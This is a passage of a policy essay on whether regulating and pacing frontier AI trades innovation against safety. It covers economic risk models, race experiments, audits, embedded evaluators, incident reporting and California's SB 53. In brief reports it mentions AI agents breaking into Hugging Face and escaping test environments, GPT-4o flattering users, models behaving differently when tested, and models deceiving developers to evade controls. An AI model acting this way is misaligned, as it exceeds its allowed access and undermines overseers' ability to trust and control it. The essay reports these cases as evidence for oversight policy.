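Investors seem to have reacted too. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares young technology companies in the European Union with similar ones in the United States before and after the law. The number of European deals fell by about 18 percent relative to the American trend, and the average deal shrank by about 40 percent. Some of the missing investment may have moved to the United States, which would be a loss for Europe but not for innovation as a whole. The study covers only the first months, when uncertainty about the law was greatest.

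Large companies may have gained from the law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside firms that provide websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers, and the market had become 17 percent more concentrated, as Sacks would predict. Fewer suppliers also meant fewer companies collecting data on each visitor, one of the law's aims.

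Most of this research leaves out that benefit. If an app that secretly sold its users' locations disappeared, the studies would count it as lost innovation and ignore the privacy its users regained. Suppose a rule keeps products worth $60 million a year off the market and also prevents $100 million of harm. A study of new products would report only the loss, though society is $40 million better off. The studies therefore show that regulation can reduce innovation, but not whether the benefits outweigh that loss.

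### The European AI Act

Europe's AI Act became law in August 2024, but so far there are mostly predictions, rather than evidence, about its effect on innovation. Cédric O, a former French minister and a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, warned in 2023 that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". He had an obvious interest in lighter rules, and his prediction has not come true. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, though one company's success does not show that compliance is cheap.

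Governments became more cautious about regulating AI anyway. Kraus reports that in the first half of 2025 the European Commission withdrew a planned law on AI liability, and Sweden's prime minister asked the EU to pause the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for most high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready.

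A rule that imposes a duty without a standard for meeting it leaves room to improve both safety and innovation. Companies pay lawyers to guess what the duty requires, and the public gets little protection from the guesses. Postponing the duty can therefore help innovation without much loss of safety, provided that somebody uses the time to finish the standards. But a delay also penalises the companies that prepared early and encourages the rest to wait next time.

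Researchers will need to wait some years to measure the Act's effect on investment or new products, as Jia and colleagues did for privacy rules. The same is true of the state laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Researchers could improve on the privacy studies by recording incidents from the start, so that they can count the incidents the rules prevent as well as any investment or products lost.

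Existing studies are even less useful for judging safeguards that require waiting. More money or better engineering can make an audit faster, but a developer that holds back a more capable model gives up speed by definition. OpenAI says that if developers cannot meet certain safety bars without slowing the growth of capabilities, they should put the safety bars first.

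## Whether slowing capabilities gives safeguards time to catch up

Delaying a more capable model is worthwhile only if people use the time to become safer. Some economists argue that slowing technology can increase risk, because it keeps humanity in a dangerous period for longer.

### The case for speed

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a mathematical model to argue that faster growth usually makes it less likely that an existential catastrophe ever happens, although new technology may make each year more dangerous. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare.

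One reason is that growth shortens the time people are exposed to a danger. Suppose people can already engineer deadly viruses but can't yet stop them, and that this carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year. The total chance is about 18 percent if good defences take 20 years to develop, and about 10 percent if they take 10. If progress stops, the danger never ends and a catastrophe eventually becomes practically certain.

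The other reason is that growth makes people richer. A rich society gains little from slightly more consumption and has a lot to lose, so it will give up more for safety. Wildavsky also expected wealth to bring safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, as a result, the danger first rises and then falls over time. They call this the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. Faster growth makes the danger start to fall sooner.

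Their formula for the danger is

δₜ = δ̄ Aₜᵅ xₜᵝ

- δₜ is the hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe per year at time t if none has happened yet.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger.
- Aₜ is the level of technology, which equals the most that society could consume.
- xₜ is the share of this that society does consume, from 0 to 1. It gives up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning risky products.
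- α is how strongly better technology raises the danger.
- β is how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

In the paper's example, danger is proportional to the level of technology (α = 1) and to the square of x, the share of output that people consume (β = 2). If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the danger doubles. If they keep their old level of consumption and devote all the gains to safety, x falls to one half and the danger halves, because 2 × (½)² = ½.

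Trammell and Aschenbrenner start the example in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology begins at 2 and grows by 2 percent a year, reaching about 9 after 75 years. With δ̄ at 0.00012 and no sacrifices for safety yet, the danger today is 0.00012 × 9, or about 0.1 percent a year. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years' growth, the yearly danger would immediately rise by 22 percent. But humanity would skip a decade in which the danger would have added up to about 1.1 percent, and the chance of long-term survival would rise from about 65 to 65.7 percent. They chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, so these figures are not forecasts.

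Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since revised the paper, most recently in January 2026. In their summary of the new version, they conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025).

Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions about AI than the model supports. The *Faster, please!* newsletter article *AI acceleration* concludes from the 2024 version that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all, and 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the new version, advises executives that they can outrun risk. The model describes all technology speeding up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. One of the main ways growth reduces danger in their model is by bringing severe regulation sooner.

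### What can reverse the result

The result depends first on where the danger comes from. The formula above describes *state risk*, the danger of living with technology at a certain level. There may also be *transition risk*, the danger of introducing something new. To include it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the formula by the speed of technological growth raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If progress goes twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level of technology, but the danger per year is 2ᶻ times as high, with z standing for ζ. This is the effect if safety policy stays the same:

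| Value of ζ | What it means | Total danger when progress doubles in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the level of technology matters | Halves |
| 1 | Each new technology is equally risky however fast it arrives | Stays the same |
| 2 | Introducing several at once makes each one riskier | Doubles |

Faster progress looks better if policy responds well, because it then leads people to take more precautions. Some precautions, such as testing a city's sewage for new viruses, also protect against many dangers at once. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the overall effect on transition risk remains ambiguous. Extracts from the new version in 2PM confirm that growth can be too fast if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments.

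Another assumption is that safeguards speed up along with everything else. In one of the paper's counterexamples, technology makes each year more dangerous, while safeguards improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on technological growth. With slow technological growth, the yearly danger might be 1/(1 + t)^1.5, where t is the number of years from now. This adds up to 2 over all future years, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If technology grows faster but safeguards improve no faster, the yearly danger might be 1/(1 + t)^0.5, which adds up without limit and makes a catastrophe certain.

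The model also depends on safety spending being effective enough. If β is no greater than α, society can't lower the danger while keeping its standard of living. Extra consumption must also lose its value quickly as people get richer, or they never give up enough of it for lasting safety. *Summary*, a digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's work, gives his objection to a 2020 version of the model, in which danger came from consumption. He thinks the worst risks probably come from technology, so consuming less may not make a society safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 version answers this, since technology raises the danger directly. But that version still assumes that people can buy enough protection, which nobody has shown for advanced AI.

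Finally, the wealth effect requires governments to spend sensibly on safety. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh explained that they may not, because future generations can't vote, each country hopes that others will pay, and a government gets little credit for preventing a disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower growth safer.

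Economists who study AI as a single gamble tend to be more cautious. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a benevolent planner would do about AI that could perform every economically valuable task better than people. They find that if the planner can't eliminate the risk of extinction, it may be best not to build such AI at all, unless human welfare can grow without limit, since the gains might then outweigh the risk. Faster, please! reports a similar result by the economist Chad Jones, who found that people might accept more risk if AI could help them live longer. These results differ from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's partly because they concern declining one technology, which avoids the danger it would bring, rather than stopping all growth, which leaves people with the dangers they already have.

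### Choosing what to speed up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *differential technological development* for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this may work better than changing the pace of all technology. For example, supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce the risk of a pandemic more than speeding up or slowing down all of biology.

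Leigh describes the risk as a contest between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. In AI, dangerous capability includes greater autonomy and skill at hacking, and defensive capacity includes alignment research, monitoring, and institutions willing to delay a release. He thinks markets favour dangerous capability, because a company can sell a more capable model, while much of the benefit of better safeguards goes to rivals and future generations. In his view, the economic problem is "the composition of innovation" rather than innovation itself.

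The main difficulty is telling useful technology from harmful technology. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that the two lie too close together to separate for long, and that military secrecy, for example, works for perhaps five years. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. In software security, tools for finding flaws help attackers as well as defenders, while finished proofs mainly help defenders.

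Changing the direction of AI progress may not be enough if its speed is itself a danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three AI companies racing to build systems that outperform top human experts. In the starting scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers this to 54 percent, while setting a common limit on the share they use to make AI more capable lowers it to 4 percent. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of the real risk.

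### How competition affects safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked whether cheaper computing power makes competing developers safer. Their developers divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Leaving out some constants,

performance = (computing power for performance)ᵇ

odds of avoiding disaster = (computing power for safety)ᵃ / performanceᶿ

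The exponent a measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, and b measures how quickly performance does. θ measures how much harder it is to make a better system safe. When developers are alike, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ × b is greater than a.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1. Computing then gets cheaper, and the developer uses four times as much for both performance and safety. The extra safety work alone would double the odds to 8 to 1, but performance also doubles, which divides the odds by 2ᶿ. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and the chance of a disaster rises from 20 to 33 percent. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 15 percent.

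The value of θ probably differs between products. Jensen and colleagues suggest that it is low for driverless cars, because few people will buy one that isn't safe. It may be higher for a general-purpose model that can do more damage as it becomes more skilled, but nobody has measured it. They also found that a developer with a large enough advantage can win without hurrying, so it can be very safe. A small advantage can make a disaster more likely, because its competitors keep racing.

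*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people behave in such a race. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk was higher the more often they had chosen unsafe development. For players who always chose it, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on their group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

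The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's last choice mattered most. In the fullest analyses, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen it.

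The result in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one analysis, but this was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In a similar analysis that left out players' first choices, the effect wasn't significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, being behind didn't seem to have this effect. The researchers also chose these exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a reckless rival than that they take risks because they are losing. It also didn't test what people do when their choices endanger everyone, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

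In Gan's model, a catastrophe ruins all three companies, but each counts only the harm to itself. A company also improves its chance of becoming the market leader by speeding up. The dangerous period lasts 18 months when the companies race and 69 months under the common limit that would be best for them jointly. Competition for the market explains most of the difference in catastrophe risk between these two cases when the risk at full speed is 75 percent. When that risk is 25 percent, competition explains 44 to 69 percent of the difference, depending on the calculation method.

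If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only partway, if at all, and the benefit is much smaller. Slowing is also technically hard. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that halves the share it devotes to more capable AI still takes only 22 months instead of 18. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September sets no limit on speed, and Gan finds that it wouldn't slow the race.

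### How much safety a delay could buy

Delay helps in this model because safety research produces knowledge that protects every later system. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts all later danger by 64 percent. Before the companies start, the danger ahead totals 1.39, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they first spend a year on safety without making AI more capable, the total falls to 1.39 × 0.36, or 0.5, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 39 percent. If the year cut later danger by only 20 percent, the chance would still be about 67 percent.

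The calculation leaves out the danger during the year of delay, which is small in this scenario because existing systems are much less dangerous than later ones. If existing systems were as dangerous as their successors, and introducing new ones added no danger, the delay would increase the total danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about exposure would then apply.

In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the danger low and to limit the delay. The danger limit is close to the 1 percent chance of catastrophe per company per month that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested as a limit. The delay limit is 12 months, about the time the group thinks a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

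Without safety research, the last system in the scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months even if the company used all its computing power for it. The company has 30 months, the 18 it would take at full speed plus 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep the danger within the limit and the delay within 12 months.

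The company must also leave enough time and computing power to build the system. Gan suggests doing safety research first and development later. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can do the same planned research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety work. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan that loses customers the least value begins with seven and a half months of safety research. They lose about 4 percent of the value of five years of service. If safety research is less productive, the loss can reach 13 percent.

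Gan took many of the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The models therefore can't establish how long a delay should be, but they show that a delay's value depends on what researchers can learn during it.

### The dispute of 2026

Dario Amodei raised the same point in explaining why he changed his mind. He writes that a pause made little sense when campaigners called for one in 2023, because developers would have had no good use for the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying them to learn about the risks of later AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical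 levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

He gave two reasons for acting in September 2026. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which he took as a warning to the whole industry. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

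Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, so that others can check whether the companies keep their promises. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with legal help from their governments. Finally, those governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says this pacing is different from a halt, and he expects progress to still seem fast.

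In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but wrote that companies and countries might need the option to buy time, and that competition discourages each of them from slowing alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that such an effort would work only if it were international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

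On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused public releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on more capable AI. Amodei also proposed a law that would include limits on how far AI may speed up its own development.

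The AI Futures Project responded in December with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Its forecasters' median estimate was that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about a fifteenth of the six weeks that Anthropic gave up. This fits Gan's finding that one company achieves little by slowing alone. But the estimate covers only when dangerous AI will arrive, and Anthropic may also have used the six weeks to make its next model safer.

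### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals, especially in China, would catch up. Amodei shares this concern and calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. A six-week delay fits within that lead, but in Gan's model the companies' preferred pace would add more than four years. A delay that long would require China's cooperation and a way to verify its compliance. Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House and China have set up for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

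Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay held up treatments that would have saved five million people. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. People disagree enormously about such risks, so they may not agree that a delay would achieve even this seemingly small reduction.

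In a study of faster biological research, Clancy shows how much this disagreement matters. Subject experts put the yearly risk of extinction from new biotechnology about 140 times as high as did superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that faster science is a mistake if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare. The future would have to be worth far more than that on the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards.

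Another objection is that slowing AI would deprive defenders of tools. Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was the need for defences against dangerous AI, and Amodei also expects AI to be among the best protections against carelessly built systems. However, defenders would keep their existing models during a pause in training. In software security, those models were already finding flaws much faster than people could repair them. More time would help maintainers with that backlog, at least while attackers also had to wait for better models. The objection is more serious where existing models aren't good enough for defence, or where an attacker ignores the pause.

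Critics also suspect the companies of self-interest. A speed limit could protect the leading companies from newcomers, much as David Sacks said costly audits would. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing could give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Gan's results partly support this suspicion, because the common pace in that model maximizes the companies' joint gain without counting what customers lose by waiting. But the model also leaves out the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the companies' interest could lead them to go either too slowly or too fast for the public. Opponents of limits can have interests too, as Jensen Huang does in selling chips.

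### Whether safeguards need time or better AI

These objections reflect a disagreement about what makes safeguards improve. If protection comes mainly from greater wealth and more capable technology, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, slowing progress delays the protection along with the danger. But if it comes mainly from months of research, testing and repair, as in their counterexample where safeguards improve with calendar time, capabilities can advance faster than people can make them safe.

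There is evidence that slowing capabilities could help safeguards catch up, but also that more capable AI can speed up safety research. Claude Opus 4.8 devised better training methods for ten known alignment failures than experienced researchers did, though somebody first had to identify those failures and find ways to measure them. Anthropic missed the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview in a 24-hour test and discovered it later through monitoring, which is a reason to allow more time.

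The timing of a delay therefore matters. If developers had stopped in 2023, they would have had weaker models to study and to help with their research, as Amodei says. If they wait too long, a dangerous system may already be in use. The case for slowing is strongest when researchers can learn from models what can go wrong and use them to help fix it, but the models can't yet cause a catastrophe. METR judges that the risk from Anthropic's models is low mainly because their abilities are limited, which suggests that late 2026 may be such a time.

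## Practices meant to build trust without slowing useful work

"Trust and innovation are not in conflict," Jensen Huang said at the White House on 29 September 2026. "Safety is how trust is earned." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called this the day's credo. But outsiders may distrust even a careful company if they can't check its work.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which Huang's remark conflates. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, and later in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), she argued that trustworthiness is a quality of a person or institution and consists of honesty, competence and reliability. Trust is other people's response, and it does good only when they place it well. Bernard Madoff's investors trusted him and lost their savings. O'Neill therefore thinks the goal should be to give people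 evidence that helps them trust only those who deserve it, rather than to increase trust. Publishing large numbers of documents may not provide that evidence.

A practice such as an audit is useful evidence only if trustworthy developers pass more often than others. Suppose that half of 100 AI developers deserve trust, and that 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest pass an audit. Then 45 trustworthy developers and 15 untrustworthy ones pass, so a customer who picks a developer that passed has a 75 percent chance of picking a trustworthy one. If untrustworthy developers can shop for a lenient auditor and 90 percent of them pass too, the chance is 50 percent, the same as with no audit. The lenient audit is then worse than no audit, because customers may still feel reassured by it.

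### What surveys of trust show

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, ran the largest recent survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). They questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 66 percent used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

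AI use is generally higher in countries where more people trust it. In emerging economies, 57 percent of people trusted AI and 80 percent used it regularly, compared with 39 and 58 percent in advanced economies. But in the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, AI use grew while the share of people who considered AI systems trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 percent and the share who were worried rose from 49 to 62 percent.

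Later surveys also found unease. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and found that half were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. That November, the public relations firm Edelman published a poll of about 5,000 people in five countries, in which 87 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans.

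None of these surveys can show that trust causes people to adopt AI. People who use a chatbot every day may come to trust it because it has worked well for them. Youth, optimism or a growing economy could raise both trust and use. Many employees use AI because their employer has bought it.

Experiments give better evidence that confidence matters. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between an algorithm's predictions and a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm work and seen its mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when it had made fewer mistakes than the human. Visible errors can therefore drive people away from a useful product. But the participants were choosing freely between forecasts, so the result is weak evidence about rare, serious failures that no customer has seen.

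The Melbourne survey also found that trust in AI was often misplaced. About 66 percent of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56 percent had made mistakes because of it. A campaign that only raised trust in AI would probably add to those mistakes.

### Testing before release and releasing in stages

Before a developer releases a model, its staff, and sometimes outsiders, test what the model can do and how it behaves. This can reveal dangerous skills and common kinds of misbehaviour while the model is still easy to withhold. Testing takes staff time and computing power, and usually delays release by days or weeks. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public shows that the results can change what a company does. But a short test can overlook a lot, including the behaviour that Anthropic's 24-hour alignment test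 missed.

Even good test results can mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked fine, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. It began to withdraw the update three days later, and afterwards said it should have paid more attention to the testers.

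Outside testers often see a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model doesn't cover, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research has a stake in this argument because it offers the deeper evaluation it recommends, but an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports it. The attack happened during internal tests, so checks on a finished model could not have prevented it.

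Staged release gives a model to a few users first and to more as the developer learns how they use it. It can reveal problems that no tester thought of, and it limits how many people those problems affect. The drawback is that everyone else has to wait. In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news. It released larger versions in steps and the full one in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published a copy of similar size. The nine months gave researchers time to study the model, but the lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show whether the delay prevented any.

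The two practices work best together. Developers can use tests to find the dangers that must never reach a user, and a small first release to find the rest. The GPT-4o update reached all of ChatGPT's users within days, but OpenAI could withdraw it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them, so it has to rely on tests alone.

### Incident reporting and the example of aviation

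On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same place and narrowly missed the ground. That crew reported the mistake to their airline, which warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

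The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a programme for reporting near misses. Few pilots wanted to confess to the agency that could take away their licence, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took it over as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts may call with questions. They remove names and other identifying details before adding the account to a public database. When several reports point to the same danger, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

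The FAA also usually won't fine people or suspend their licence if they broke a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA has received more than two million reports. Filling in a form doesn't delay any flights, so this practice slows work about as little as any safety practice can.

The evidence that voluntary reporting works consists mostly of cases in which someone corrected a particular hazard after a report. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and weather radar also improved, and nobody can separate their effects from those of reporting. The number of reports can't measure danger either, because people choose whether to send them.

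AI developers could use something similar. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed tests in which models had reached systems outside their test environments. The companies disclosed this only after the models had affected other people's computers. If engineers at one company had confidentially reported an early near miss, the others might have checked their own barriers sooner.

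An incident-reporting scheme for AI would have two problems that aviation's does not. The first is that AI companies guard the details of their models, and removing names from a report doesn't hide much when only a handful of companies could have had the accident. Pilots have good reason to warn one another, because they share the danger with their passengers and use much the same aircraft and airports as their rivals. The second problem is that AI failures may go unnoticed. Pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, but OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

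### Outside audits and who pays for them

An outside auditor checks whether a company does what it says, for example whether its monitoring covers every model that staff use. This can reveal neglect that the company has missed or would prefer to hide. The company pays the auditor's fees, and staff spend time finding documents and answering questions, but the audit need not delay a release if it starts early.

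The best evidence on whether audits work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), studied 473 of these factories over two years. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

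The auditors did much the same work in both groups, but the groups differed in who hired the auditors and whether anybody checked their work. An AI model's alignment is harder to measure than pollution, so someone auditing a model has more room for honest error and for judgement that favours the client.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan for pacing, have nearly the same access as a company's own staff. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. The company also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it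 wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

The team has six METR employees with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

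Such evaluators can examine a model during training and see how staff respond when it misbehaves. Because they work alongside the developers, they don't have to add a waiting period before release. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and a greater risk of leaks, since an evaluator with inside access to several leading companies will be an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive and called both incidents near misses.

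Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the arrangement will fail. He says bank supervisors can do their job because the law puts them there, while Anthropic's evaluators have no such backing. He also asks who pays the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors do, the evaluators depend on the people they judge. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

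Anthropic's own criteria partly address this. Under them, evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. Its October review of Anthropic's risk report was critical, which would be surprising from a captured auditor. But Karpf's point about authority still holds, because Anthropic can end the access at any time, which gives an evaluator who wants to keep it a reason to be lenient.

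Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or refute each one, then report the results publicly. For example, a developer might claim that monitoring covers every agent with internet access. Evaluators could show that this claim is false, unlike a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

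### Published risk reports

In a risk report, a developer describes what its models could do wrong, how likely it thinks that is, and what it relies on to prevent it. Writing one takes skilled people away from other work, but development can continue in the meantime. Outsiders can use the report to find gaps in the developer's reasoning and, later, to compare its predictions with what happened.

Readers of a risk report can judge only what the company includes. The examples that made METR doubt Anthropic's monitoring appeared only in the confidential version, so someone who read the public report would have formed too favourable a view. This is O'Neill's worry about disclosure. A risk report is much more useful when someone independent has seen the evidence behind it, because otherwise a careless company could publish a report as reassuring as a careful company's.

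### What California's SB 53 requires

California turned several of these practices into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10 to the power of 26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

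- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment and of any part that outside evaluators played
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
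- regularly send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish those who report serious dangers.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lets each company write its own safety plan, but sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of that plan. It does not require an outside audit.

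This design adds little burden for a careful company, because the leading developers were already publishing such plans. Its weakness is that a vague plan is easy to follow. In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026), Cofone criticises the wider tendency for AI providers to set the standards by which others judge their systems. The penalty is also small, only 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company that counts as large.

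The reporting duty is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company could argue that it need not report a similar one. Aviation's reporting system collects the kind of near miss that this definition may leave out. The state's first public summary of the reports is due in January 2027, so there is little evidence yet of what the duty reveals.

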